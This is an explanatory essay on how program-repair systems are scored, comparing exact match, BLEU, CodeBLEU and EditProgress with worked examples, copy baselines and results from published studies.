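One advantage of exact match is that a system cannot raise its score by copying the faulty code. Lu and colleagues included a baseline that returns the faulty method unchanged. It scored 0 by exact match, since the faulty and fixed methods differ in every pair in the dataset. By BLEU, it scored 78 out of 100 on the small methods and 91 on the medium ones. Cai and Jiang saw the same pattern with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, so they made exact match their main measure. In the original evaluation of CodeBLEU, exact match also agreed with human ratings of repairs better than CodeBLEU did.

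The best defence of exact match is that very small bugs, such as a `<` that should be `<=`, leave little room for more than one sensible fix. The results of Wang and colleagues partly support this. When a tool produced the developers' own patch, that patch changed 2.3 lines on average. When a tool edited a different place, the developers had changed 5.7 lines on average, a statistically significant difference. But when a tool edited the same place differently, the developers had changed 2.7 lines on average, which is not significantly more than 2.3. So even small fixes can have alternatives, such as ChatGPT's fix for `gcd`.

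### How large the undercount is

If the developer patches are correct, exact match gives a minimum for the share of correct patches. Researchers can find out how much higher the true share is by scoring the same output both by exact match and by running it.

*Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models* (Saboor Yaraghi, Holden and colleagues, 2024) measures both exact match and successful execution for a related task, repairing tests that stop compiling or start failing after a program changes. The researchers collected 45,373 test updates from 59 Java projects and ran the developers' versions to check that they pass, so every exact match also passes. On the 7,103 updates kept for evaluation, their best model matched the developers' version in 66.1% of cases, and 80.0% of its repairs ran successfully.

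About 990 repairs therefore ran but differed from the developers' version. Some may be wrong, since a test that checks less is easier to pass. The share of correct repairs probably lies between the two figures, and exact match undercounts it by at most 14 percentage points.

The gap is much wider when the correct programs were not written as small edits. In *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023), Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues took beginners' Python programs from a website that marks exercises automatically, and paired each wrong program with the correct one that the same student submitted later. One baseline looks up the most similar correct program that anyone submitted for the same exercise. All of its answers are correct, because the website had already accepted them, but only 8.46% exactly match the student's own solution.

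Shirafuji and colleagues also trained a language model, CodeT5, on these pairs. It matched the student's solution in 44.48% of cases. With ten attempts per program, it produced at least one version that passed the website's hidden tests for 88.34% of the wrong programs. Part of this gap comes from the extra attempts, so it doesn't directly measure how many correct repairs exact match misses.

The table shows, for each comparison, what share of the acceptable repairs matched the reference exactly.

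| Repairs | Exact match | Acceptable by another standard | Share of acceptable repairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten repair tools on Defects4J (Wang and colleagues) | 132 patches | 177 patches judged correct | 75% |
| Repaired tests, best model (Saboor Yaraghi and colleagues) | 66.1% | 80.0% ran successfully | 83% |
| Looked-up student programs (Shirafuji and colleagues) | 8.46% | 100% passed | 8% |

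The share of correct patches that are identical to the developers' varies between systems in the same experiment, so exact match can rank systems wrongly, and readers can't correct for this by adjusting all the scores upwards by the same factor. Among the tools that Wang and colleagues examined, ACS produced 17 correct patches, of which 16 were identical to the developers', and JAID produced 25, of which 14 were identical. Counting matches puts ACS ahead, even though JAID has eight more correct patches. Nopol produced four correct patches and no matches.

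The ranking of language models can also depend on whether repairs are compared with the developers' or run. With the simplest of the four input formats that Saboor Yaraghi and colleagues tried, CodeT5+ beat PLBART on exact match, 61.0% to 54.0%. When the researchers ran the repairs, PLBART was slightly ahead, 78.0% to 77.2%. A lead of several points in exact match can therefore mean only that one system's repairs look more like the developers'.

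### How recent papers use exact match

Exact match remains in use mainly because most collections of bug fixes have no tests. Cai and Jiang give this as their reason for not running any patches in their 2025 study, which covered six datasets in four programming languages. They tested whether models learn repair better from a few hundred examples with prompt tuning, which adds instructions to the input and trains them together with the model. For the two CodeT5+ models, prompt tuning increased exact match by an average of 87% over ordinary fine-tuning.

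In a comparison like this, the same model writes both sets of patches, so the undercount probably affects both similarly. But the 87% is a relative increase, and on Defects4J it comes from a test set of only 64 bugs. On those bugs, the smaller CodeT5+ model rose from 5.21% to 14.06%, or from about three matching patches to nine. A few correct patches that didn't match could change that gap considerably. Defects4J also has tests, so the researchers could have run the patches for these 64 bugs.

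*ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact match a smaller role. The benchmark contains 200 errors that stopped large C and C++ projects, such as the Bitcoin software and the security library OpenSSL, from compiling. Li and colleagues tested twelve language models and recorded whether the repaired project compiles, whether the repair preserves what the program is meant to do, and whether it is identical to the developers' fix. The first two measures show whether a repair works. OpenAI's GPT-5 got the project to compile in 73% of cases, but only 41% of its patches were valid. Li and colleagues use exact match only to show how closely the models' repairs agree with the developers' own, so a correct patch that looks different is not a measurement error.

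## BLEU: shared word sequences between patch and reference

Exact match gives all three `gcd` candidates 0, so a patch with a few symbols out of order scores the same as one full of nonsense. BLEU gives partial credit. It splits the candidate and the reference into tokens, counts the runs of one, two, three and four tokens that they share, and combines the counts into a score between 0 and 1, which most papers multiply by 100. A run of n consecutive tokens is an n-gram, so `return a ;` contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram.

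### Origin in machine translation

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU as a quick, inexpensive substitute for human judges of machine translation, who took weeks or months to evaluate a system. They assumed that the best machine translation is the one that most resembles a professional translator's version.

To test this, they collected five English translations of the same Chinese news stories. Three came from commercial translation programs, one from a native English speaker, and one from a person who was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated a sample of 250 translated sentences from 1 to 5. On the full set of 500 source sentences, the programs had BLEU scores of 5.3, 8.3 and 9.3 out of 100, the non-native translator 19.3, and the native English speaker 25.7. The English-speaking raters ranked the five translations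 in the same order as BLEU. The Chinese-speaking raters, who could check the meaning against the original, saw no reliable difference between the two human translators, although their BLEU scores were about six points apart.

This is good evidence that BLEU can rank translation systems over hundreds of sentences, which is all Papineni and colleagues claim. They warn that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgement. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses many points if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expect such errors to cancel out over a large test set, because BLEU treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, point out that nobody had validated BLEU in this way for code generation.

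### The formula

BLEU is based mainly on the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. With a plain count, a bad candidate can score high. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the plain share is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each count, so that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the clipped share is 2/7.

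For each n from 1 to 4, the clipped precision is

pₙ = (clipped number of shared n-grams) / (number of n-grams in the candidate)

A very short candidate can still do well by this measure. The two words "of the" would get full marks against any reference that contains them. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

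BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Candidates that are too long need no extra penalty, because their surplus n-grams already lower the precisions. The full score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Papineni and colleagues chose it because precision falls steeply as n grows, so an ordinary average would depend mostly on the single-word precision. They stopped at n = 4 because that agreed best with the English-speaking judges, though 3 and 5 did about as well.

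BLEU also allows several references for one sentence. It then counts matches for an n-gram up to the largest number of times that n-gram occurs in any one reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate.

### BLEU on gcd

Many repair papers compare whole methods. The developer's version of `gcd` opens with `public static int gcd(int a, int b) {` and ends with a closing brace. The two lines between them are:

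```java
if (b == 0) return a;
else return gcd(b, a % b);
```

The whole method, which serves as the reference, has 33 tokens if every name, keyword, operator, bracket, comma and semicolon counts as one, so it has 32 2-grams, 31 3-grams and 30 4-grams. Candidates A and B differ from it only in the last `return` statement, and candidate C replaces the whole body with a loop.

| | Candidate A (faulty line unchanged) | Candidate B (`gcd(a, b)`) | Candidate C (loop) |
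|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Shared 1-grams | 33/33 | 31/31 | 25/39 |
| Shared 2-grams | 30/32 | 27/30 | 18/38 |
| Shared 3-grams | 26/31 | 25/29 | 12/37 |
| Shared 4-grams | 23/30 | 23/28 | 9/36 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.938 | 1 |
| BLEU | 88.1 | 83.8 | 39.6 |
| Computes the gcd | no | no | yes |

For candidate A, the product of the four fractions is 0.603, and its fourth root is 0.881. Candidate A has all the right tokens, so p₁ is 1. Only two of its 2-grams, `( a` and `, b`, are missing from the developer's version.

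Candidate B contains the pair `a ,` twice, in the parameter list and in the recursive call, but the developer's version contains it only once, so clipping limits the pair to one match. Candidate B is also two tokens shorter than the developer's version, which lowers its score by about 6%.

All nine of candidate C's shared 4-grams come from the method's first line, which no candidate changes. C's body uses Euclid's algorithm, as the developers' body does, but the two bodies share no run of four tokens.

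BLEU thus scores candidates A and B, which never return, more than twice as high as candidate C, which works. Adding the loop as a second reference would raise C's score to 100 and leave the other two scores unchanged. But a bug usually comes with only one reference fix, and nobody can list every correct program in advance.

### Corpus scores and smoothing

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU as a corpus score, calculated over a whole test set. They add up the shared n-grams of all sentences, divide by the number of n-grams in all candidates, and calculate a single brevity penalty from the total lengths. Many code papers instead average a separate score for each item, which can give a very different result.

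This example scores only the `return` statement. Candidate A has `return gcd(a % b, b);` and the developer's patch has `return gcd(b, a % b);`, each with ten tokens. The 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 10/10, 7/9, 3/8 and 0/7. Because no 4-gram matches, the product of the precisions is 0, and so is the BLEU score.

Smoothing prevents this. A common method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each fraction for n = 2, 3 and 4. The fractions become 8/10, 4/9 and 1/8, and the score rises from 0 to 45.9.

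Now suppose that a test set has just two bugs and that the system repeats the developer's ten-token statement exactly for the other one.

| Method of calculation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Average of two unsmoothed scores (0 and 100) | 50.0 |
| Average of two smoothed scores (45.9 and 100) | 73.0 |
| One corpus score from the pooled counts (20/20, 16/18, 11/16, 7/14) | 74.3 |

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the BLEU score. Shirafuji and colleagues used one that can break a long name into several pieces, so a name that appears in both programs can count several times. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, surveyed 24 studies of machine learning for code review and found that the papers rarely gave these details, though the published code usually included them. Without these details, a difference of a few points between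 two papers means little.

### Why unchanged code dominates the score

Unlike a translator, who replaces every word of a sentence, a programmer who fixes a bug usually changes only a few tokens. Almost all n-grams in the faulty program therefore already match the developer's fixed version.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a method has L tokens and one in the middle is wrong. That token belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, and if none of these occurs elsewhere in the reference, the precisions are (L−1)/L, (L−3)/(L−1), (L−5)/(L−2) and (L−7)/(L−3). Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

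BLEU = [ (L−5)(L−7) / (L(L−2)) ]^(1/4)

| Tokens in the code compared | BLEU with one wrong token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65.8 |
| 25 | 89.0 |
| 50 | 94.8 |
| 100 | 97.4 |

Every row has the same bug, which may make the program fail completely. The score rises only because more correct code surrounds the bug.

### The copy baseline

The copy baseline, which returns the faulty code unchanged, shows how much of a BLEU score comes from code that was already right. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) compared this baseline with five trained models on the mined Java fixes that later became the CodeXGLUE repair task.

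| Method | BLEU, small methods | BLEU, medium methods | Exact match, small | Exact match, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the faulty code | 78.06 | 90.91 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 72.08 | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 89.25 | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| RoBERTa (code) | 77.30 | 90.07 | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 91.07 | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 80.02 | 91.31 | 17.3% | 9.1% |

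LSTM is an older type of neural network, and the other four models are transformers, the type used in today's language models. The last three had learned from large amounts of code before the researchers trained them on bug fixes.

Copying the buggy code unchanged gets a higher BLEU score than four of the five models on small methods and three of the five on medium ones. On small methods, CodeBERT reproduced the developer's fix for about one bug in six and still scored lower than the copy. When a model reproduces the developer's fix, it gains only the points that the copy was missing, about 22 on average. When it fails, it may also change code that was correct and lose points that the copy keeps.

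BLEU also doesn't reflect how hard the task is. From small to medium methods, CodeBERT's exact match falls from 16.4% to 5.2%, while its BLEU rises from 77 to 91. Medium methods are harder to fix, but their BLEU is higher because more of their text is already correct.

Guo and colleagues also tested this baseline on translating Java into C#, a similar programming language. Returning the Java code unchanged scored 18.54 BLEU, against 80.58 for GraphCodeBERT, so a high score on that task comes mostly from the changes a model makes.

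On the beginners' Python programs of Shirafuji and colleagues, BLEU produces exactly the wrong order.

| Method | BLEU | Wrong programs repaired, as judged by hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the wrong program | 90.80 | 0% |
| Seq2Seq, a neural network trained on the task | 88.67 | 52% with ten attempts |
| Look up the most similar correct program | 66.25 | 100% |

The students' own corrections changed only about 11 characters on average, so the wrong programs were already close to the references. Shirafuji and colleagues give BLEU "for reference" and warn that it ignores whether a program works, but they also stopped training once BLEU on a separate set of programs had not improved for five rounds. The Seq2Seq network's best score on that set was 88.84, below the score for copying the wrong programs unchanged in the test set. A network's BLEU score can stop rising while the network is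 still learning to fix bugs, or keep rising because it is learning to leave more code unchanged.

Copying the input unchanged doesn't always get the highest BLEU score. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) gave models a few lines of code and a reviewer's comment, and asked for the revised lines. Copying the input scored 58.75, while three trained models scored 77.03, 80.82 and 82.61. The models' exact match rates were in the same order, at 15.08%, 24.41% and 30.32%. These inputs are excerpts around a change, not whole methods, so unchanged code probably makes up less of the text.

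Even here, more than two thirds of the best model's BLEU score was available for doing nothing, and its exact match rate is twice that of the weakest model while its BLEU score is only 7% higher. Li, Duan and colleagues treat exact match as the more important measure because a small change in code can stop it from compiling or running. One of their examples concerns a condition that calls a method on a dialog window before checking that the window exists:

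```java
if (progressDialog.isShowing() && progressDialog != null) {
```

The reviewer asked for the two checks to swap places. The model T5 deleted the existence check, and the model CodeT5 changed `&&` to `||`. Both versions still crash if the window does not exist, although each is almost identical to the code the reviewer wanted.

In program repair, BLEU's errors consistently favour the system that changes the least code, so they do not cancel out over many patches as Papineni and colleagues expected them to over many sentences.

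### Scoring only the changed code

One possible remedy is to leave unchanged code out of the comparison. Namavar, Nashid and Mesbah (2021) did this, though for other reasons, in *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Program Repair*. They trained models on single JavaScript statements without surrounding code, and calculated smoothed BLEU between the model's statement and the correct one. In one of their examples, the buggy statement was `setTimeout(delay, fn)` and the correct one was `setTimeout(fn, delay)`.

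This removes the effect of the method's length. A copy of the faulty `setTimeout` call scores 35.9 with the smoothing described above, far below the 78 to 91 that the copy baseline scores on whole Java methods. For `gcd`, candidate A falls from 88.1 to 45.9, and candidate B falls to 35.8.

Candidate C replaces the entire body, so it has no single statement to compare. Comparing its body with the developer's gives a BLEU score of 15.8. The two broken programs still score higher because, unlike C, they reuse the developer's tokens.

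A faulty line can also score well when scored alone. In bug 20 of JFreeChart, described earlier, two of the five arguments in a call are wrong. The faulty line shares 11 of its 13 tokens and 4 of its 10 4-grams with the correct one, and scores 59.2 without any smoothing. The fix changes two names, and here too the rest of the line was already correct.

BLEU scores for short texts also depend heavily on smoothing. Without it, any statement that shares no 4-gram with the reference scores 0, whether it is nearly right or completely wrong. Candidate A's statement and the copied `setTimeout` call both score 0 for this reason.

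The hardest problem is deciding which lines to compare. In the JFreeChart bug that Wang and colleagues studied, SimFix's correct patch changed a different method from the one the developers changed. If an evaluator compares only the lines the developers changed, SimFix's version still contains the faulty code there, so the correct patch scores the same as no patch.

### Reporting the gain over copying

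Another remedy is to keep scoring the whole method but report the system's improvement over the copy baseline, most simply by subtracting the baseline's BLEU from the system's. On the small Java methods, GraphCodeBERT then scores +1.96, CodeBERT −0.64 and the transformer without pretraining −0.85. These differences are much more informative than three scores near 80, because they show that copying the input unchanged already achieves most of each score.

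Subtracting the same number from every system's score does not change their ranking. A negative gain also does not mean that a system is useless, since the transformer reproduced 14.7% of the developers' fixes. On the Python programs, the method that always returns a correct program has a gain of −24.55, while the copy, which never returns a correct one, has a gain of 0.

A refined version, called EditProgress, measures the gain bug by bug. As Heumüller and Ortmeier explain it, an evaluator counts the edits needed to turn the faulty code into the reference, k₁, and the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference, k₂:

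EditProgress = (k₁ − k₂) / k₁

A copy of the faulty code gets 0% and an exact match with the reference gets 100%. A candidate gets a negative score if it is further from the reference than the faulty code was. If inserting, deleting or replacing one token counts as one edit, the faulty `gcd` is four edits from the developer's version.

| Candidate | Edits to reach the developer's version | EditProgress |
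|---|---|---|
| A (faulty line unchanged) | 4 | 0% |
| B (`gcd(a, b)`) | 3 | 25% |
| C (loop) | 18 | −350% |

EditProgress correctly gives candidate A a score of zero. It rates candidate B a quarter of the way to a repair, although B fails on the same inputs as A. The only working program gets by far the lowest score. A program that is a few edits from the reference may save a programmer some typing, but that does not make it partly correct.

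Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend using a measure of partial progress only alongside other measures, with exact match as the main one for revising code. They also report that rankings can change with the measure. In one comparison, the system AutoTransform ranked first by EditProgress but was not among the top three by exact match.

Edit distance is more useful after the tests have run. Shirafuji and colleagues had CodeT5 write 100 candidates for each wrong program, discarded those that failed the tests, and suggested the remaining candidate closest to the student's code. For the programs CodeT5 repaired, these suggestions were 6.84 characters away from the student's code on average. Because this distance is measured from the student's faulty program and not from a reference fix, it measures how easy the repair is for the student to follow, while the tests determine whether it works.

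## CodeBLEU: adding syntax and data flow

BLEU treats a program as a sequence of words, so using the wrong variable lowers the score about as much as a harmless renaming. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that keeps BLEU and adds three comparisons designed for code. They point out that a programming language has few keywords, which matter more than other words. Code also has a tree structure, and its instructions have fixed meanings, so software can work out some of how a program uses its variables.

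Ren and colleagues thought that running the programs instead would be impractical as a general measure because it needs a compiler and computing resources for every programming language.

CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

By default, α, β, γ and δ are all 0.25. Ren and colleagues recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for general use, which gives most of the weight to the syntax tree (Match_ast) and the data flow (Match_df).

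### The four parts

BLEU is the ordinary score from the previous section. BLEU_weight looks only at single tokens and counts each keyword, such as `int` or `return`, five times as much as any other token:

p = (weight of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference) / (weight of all the candidate's tokens)

As in BLEU, a token counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, and the brevity penalty lowers the score of short candidates. Candidate C, the loop version of `gcd`, has 39 tokens, 8 of them keywords. It shares 25 tokens with the developer's method, 6 of them keywords. Its score is (6 × 5 + 19) / (8 × 5 + 31) = 49/71, or 69.0 out of 100.

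Match_ast compares the syntax trees of both programs. The tree-sitter parser builds the trees, and the evaluator removes their leaves so that the choice of names does not matter. A subtree is a node and everything below it.

Match_ast = (number of the reference's subtrees also found in the candidate) / (number of subtrees in the reference)

Because a subtree contains everything below its top node, one difference deep inside a program also spoils the match for every construct around it.

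Match_df compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value. Ren and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a function that should return the mean of an array. A candidate that returns `x` instead of `y` scores 95.47 by BLEU and 100 by syntax tree, although it returns the wrong quantity and its data flow differs from the reference's.

Each occurrence of a variable yields one data-flow item, which records the variable and the variables its value comes from. The developer's `gcd` has seven items. Two are for the parameters `a` and `b`, whose values come from no other variable, and the other five are for the method's three reads of `b` and two reads of `a`. The evaluator renames the variables in order of appearance (`var_0`, `var_1`) and ignores their positions.

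Match_df = (number of the reference's data-flow items also found in the candidate) / (number of data-flow items in the reference)

The table applies these definitions to the three candidates for `gcd`. Divided up as tree-sitter does it, the developer's method has 18 subtrees.

| | Candidate A (faulty line unchanged) | Candidate B (`gcd(a, b)`) | Candidate C (loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 88.1 | 83.8 | 39.6 |
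| BLEU_weight | 100 | 93.8 | 69.0 |
| Match_ast | 18/18 | 10/18 | 11/18 |
| Match_df | 7/7 | 6/7 | 7/7 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 97.0 | 79.7 | 67.4 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 98.8 | 74.3 | 75.3 |
| Computes the gcd | no | no | yes |

Candidate C gains the most from the three new parts, and with the recommended weights it overtakes candidate B by one point. But candidate A, which has its two arguments in the wrong order, now scores almost 100. The order of single tokens doesn't affect BLEU_weight, and positions don't affect Match_df. In the syntax tree, the argument `b` is a leaf. Once the evaluator removes it, both argument lists contain only the same remainder calculation.

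### The two worked examples in the CodeBLEU paper

Ren and colleagues illustrate the measure with two candidates for a short Java method that has one parameter, `d`. The first has four mistakes: it converts the result to `float` instead of `int`, uses an undeclared variable `c` in one place, writes 0.0 for 0, and lacks a closing brace. The second is correct and differs from the reference only in naming the parameter `c`.

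| | Faulty candidate | Correct candidate, variable renamed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75.43 | 75.71 |
| BLEU_weight | 74.91 | 76.46 |
| Match_ast | 61.90 (13 of 21 subtrees) | 100 |
| Match_df | 66.67 (2 of 3 items) | 100 |
| CodeBLEU | 69.73 | 88.04 |

The faulty candidate loses a data-flow item because `c` has no declaration to supply its value. The scores for the correct candidate come from the paper's text and average 88.04, but the caption of the figure showing this candidate gives 68.14 for BLEU and 83.97 for CodeBLEU.

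These examples show CodeBLEU at its best. BLEU gives almost the same score to a program that doesn't compile and one that works, while CodeBLEU separates them by 18 points, or by 29 with the recommended weights (66.5 against 95.2). But the program that doesn't compile still scores about two thirds of the maximum, and the examples were chosen to show the kinds of difference that CodeBLEU's new parts measure. A renamed variable is also the easiest kind of correct variation to recognise.

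### Wrong operators and constants

Many bugs leave the tree and the data flow alone. This method adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```java
static int sum(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
    return total;
}
```

Suppose a candidate has `i < n` in place of `i <= n`. The loop stops one step early, and `sum(5)` returns 10 instead of 15. The operator is a leaf of the syntax tree, so the tree without leaves stays the same. The data flow also stays the same, because both comparisons read `i` and `n`.

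| Part | Score of the candidate with `i < n` |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 92.3 |
| BLEU_weight | 98.4 |
| Match_ast | 100 |
| Match_df | 100 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 97.7 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 99.1 |

A wrong constant has the same effect. If the candidate starts with `total = 100`, then `sum(5)` returns 115, and every score in the table is the same as before. The number is a leaf of the syntax tree, so it doesn't affect the syntax match, and changing it doesn't alter which variable gets its value from which. Either mistake lowers only the two scores that compare tokens, and it changes just one token out of 35. The recommended weights reduce the penalty further, because they move weight from these two scores to the syntax and data-flow scores.

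This is a serious weakness in a measure for program repair, where such small mistakes are common. Five of the 40 QuixBugs programs, for example, have a wrong comparison operator. A system that returned these five unrepaired would get perfect syntax and data-flow scores.

CodeBLEU can also fail to detect a change in the order of operands. PyPI's *CodeBLEU* page, which documents an unofficial Python package for calculating the score, compares a function that returns `a + b` with a reference that returns `second + first`. The syntax and data-flow scores are both 100, which is fair because order doesn't matter in addition. But if both functions subtracted instead, one would return the negative of the other, and all four component scores would stay the same.

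### Correct programs with a different structure

A program that behaves correctly but is structured differently from the developer's gets a lower score. Candidate C lacks seven of the 18 subtrees in the developer's `gcd`. Four are the `if` statement, the recursive `return`, the call and its argument list, which C replaces with a loop. The other three are the method body, the method and the whole program text, which don't match because they contain the first four.

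Candidate C keeps all of the developer's data-flow items, though this is partly luck. The developer's version never assigns a new value to a variable, so it has only simple items, and the loop contains all of them. The loop also has four items of its own, for example that `a` gets its value from `t`. These don't lower the score, because Match_df counts only how much of the reference appears in the candidate. If the developers had written the loop and the repair system the recursion, the recursion would have only seven of the loop's 11 items, and the data-flow score would be 64 instead of 100.

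*ReCode* (2022), a study of how well code-writing models cope with small changes to their input, altered the syntax and formatting of Python code without changing its behaviour, then compared each result with the original using the two structural parts of CodeBLEU. Of these transformations, 77% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for syntax and 89% for data flow. The low scores came from transformations such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or inserting code that never runs. So the structural scores stay high after most light editing, but fall after the kind of restructuring that separates one programmer's correct fix from another's.

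The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. *VISION* (2024), a paper on an AI assistant for operating scientific instruments, compares code that two language models wrote for the same request. Both programs step through a range of angles and take a half-second measurement at each. The paper scores them against two references that do the same thing, but one names the exposure-time setting when it passes the value and the other passes only the value.

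| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Mistral-NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU with the first reference | 78.2 | 53.0 |
| CodeBLEU with the second reference | 43.3 | 82.4 |

All four programs are equivalent, so any difference between the two models' scores is measurement error. Yet each model leads by at least 25 points with one of the two references. Almost all of this reversal comes from CodeBLEU's two token-based parts. The data-flow score is 100 in all four cases, and the two models get the same syntax score with each reference.

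### The validation experiment on repairs

Ren and colleagues tested whether CodeBLEU agrees with human judgement on three tasks: writing code from a description, translating Java into C#, and repairing Java methods. For repair, they used the mined bug fixes of Tufano and colleagues. They trained an LSTM, a transformer, and a transformer initialised from CodeBERT, and calculated the automatic scores on 500 randomly chosen test samples. Ten people familiar with Java and C# then rated the systems' output on 50 of the test samples, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

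| System | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90.35 | 3.00% | 80.81 | 1.378 |
| Transformer | 91.40 | 7.01% | 82.16 | 1.545 |
| Transformer with CodeBERT | 92.80 | 17.6% | 83.85 | 2.022 |
| Correlation with the human rating, as published | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 | |

The judges thought most of the repairs were bad and gave the three systems average ratings between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5, while CodeBLEU gave all three more than 80 out of 100. From the worst system to the best, the human ratings rise by almost half and CodeBLEU by 4%. A reader who saw only the CodeBLEU scores would think that all three systems were good and nearly equal.

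The correlations are Pearson coefficients, which measure how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. On the other two tasks, CodeBLEU correlated with the judges' ratings more strongly than BLEU or exact match did, though only slightly more than exact match for translation (0.970 against 0.968). On repair, exact match had the highest correlation. Ren and colleagues explain that these repairs are small fixes to a given method, so there is usually only one right answer, and the judges rated the output by that answer. They still expect CodeBLEU to be the better measure for writing code in general.

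The published averages fit this explanation well. If the judges gave 5 to every exact match and a fixed low mark to everything else, the low mark needed to produce those averages would be nearly the same for all three systems, at about 1.27 for the LSTM, 1.28 for the transformer and 1.39 for the system with CodeBERT. However, judges who rate repairs by their closeness to the developer's fix will naturally agree with a measure that does the same. Nobody ran the repairs, so the experiment does not show whether either measure, or the judges' marks, distinguished working code from broken code.

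Each correlation is also computed from only three points, one per system, so it depends only on the order of the systems and on where the middle one lies between the other two. In the judges' scores, the transformer is 26% of the way from the LSTM to the best system. It is 27% of the way in exact match, 43% in BLEU and 44% in CodeBLEU. Exact match therefore correlates almost perfectly with the judges' scores, and the correlations for BLEU and CodeBLEU should be about equal to each other.

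The published figures are inconsistent with this. Recalculating the correlations from the table reproduces those for exact match and CodeBLEU, but gives 0.982 for BLEU, not 0.923. The same calculation reproduces the published BLEU correlations for the other two tasks, so either the BLEU scores for repair or the 0.923 must be wrong. If the scores are right, BLEU agreed with the judges slightly better than CodeBLEU did on repair, and the 5.6-point improvement that Ren and colleagues report for this task disappears.

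Three systems are too few to settle which measure is better. Any measure that puts these three in the right order has a correlation of at least 0.70 with the ratings, and a random order is right one time in six. If scores and ratings were unrelated random numbers from normal distributions, a correlation at least as strong as 0.979, positive or negative, would occur about 13% of the time. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues had five models for one of their datasets, which gave ten pairs to compare. They considered that too few to study how large a difference in scores has to be to be meaningful, so they created artificial models by mixing the output of real ones. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, compared ten models by running their code.

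Ren and colleagues also checked whether CodeBLEU reliably distinguishes the systems. They divided the 500 samples into 20 blocks of 25, compared the systems block by block, and found statistically significant differences for all three tasks. The difference between 82 and 84 is therefore probably not due to which bugs happened to be in the test set, but it may not reflect better repairs, since a system could also score higher by leaving more code unchanged.

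The choice of weights rests on the same data. Ren and colleagues tried seven combinations, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 had the highest correlations across the three tasks (0.980 for repair). They note that 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 does better on repair, at 0.984. BLEU_weight alone reaches 0.985, which they attribute to the many repair bugs that involve wrong names or keywords. With three systems, differences of this size mean nothing, so they are not evidence that BLEU_weight, which ignores token order and gives candidate A full marks, is the best of the four parts for judging repairs.

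### Differences between implementations

Two implementations of CodeBLEU can give different scores for the same code. The scripts Microsoft published with CodeXGLUE differ from the CodeBLEU paper in several ways.

Microsoft's *syntax match* script does not count a leaf as a subtree by itself, but it keeps each leaf's type, such as "identifier" or "integer", inside the larger subtrees. Candidate A therefore matches 11 of the 18 subtrees instead of all of them, because its arguments are in a different order. Its CodeBLEU falls from 97.0 to 87.3, still the highest of the three. Operators and the values of constants make no difference in either version.

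The script also lets one candidate subtree match several identical reference subtrees. If the reference has two `int` parameters and the candidate has only one, the script counts both as matched, whereas the paper's formula would count one.

Before comparing programs, the script removes comments by Java's rules, whatever the language. Two slashes start a comment in Java but mean integer division in Python, so the script would delete the rest of any Python line from that operator onward.

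Some references contain no data flow, such as a method that only returns 0. If none of the references in a test set has any, Microsoft's data-flow script prints a warning with a suggestion to ignore the score, and returns 0. The main script still adds this 0 to the total, so a perfect copy of the references would score 75 with equal weights and 60 with the recommended ones. Lu and colleagues discarded functions without data flow when they prepared the translation data for CodeXGLUE.

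Tokenization matters even more. Microsoft's *calc code bleu*, the main script, splits code only at spaces. `return gcd(b, a % b);` becomes five tokens and `return gcd(b,a%b);` becomes two, and the only token they share is `return`. Unless the evaluator first puts spaces around every symbol, the score partly reflects how the programmer formats code. This probably explains some of the swings in the *VISION* example, where one model wrote `1.5 + 0.02` and the other `1.5+0.02`.

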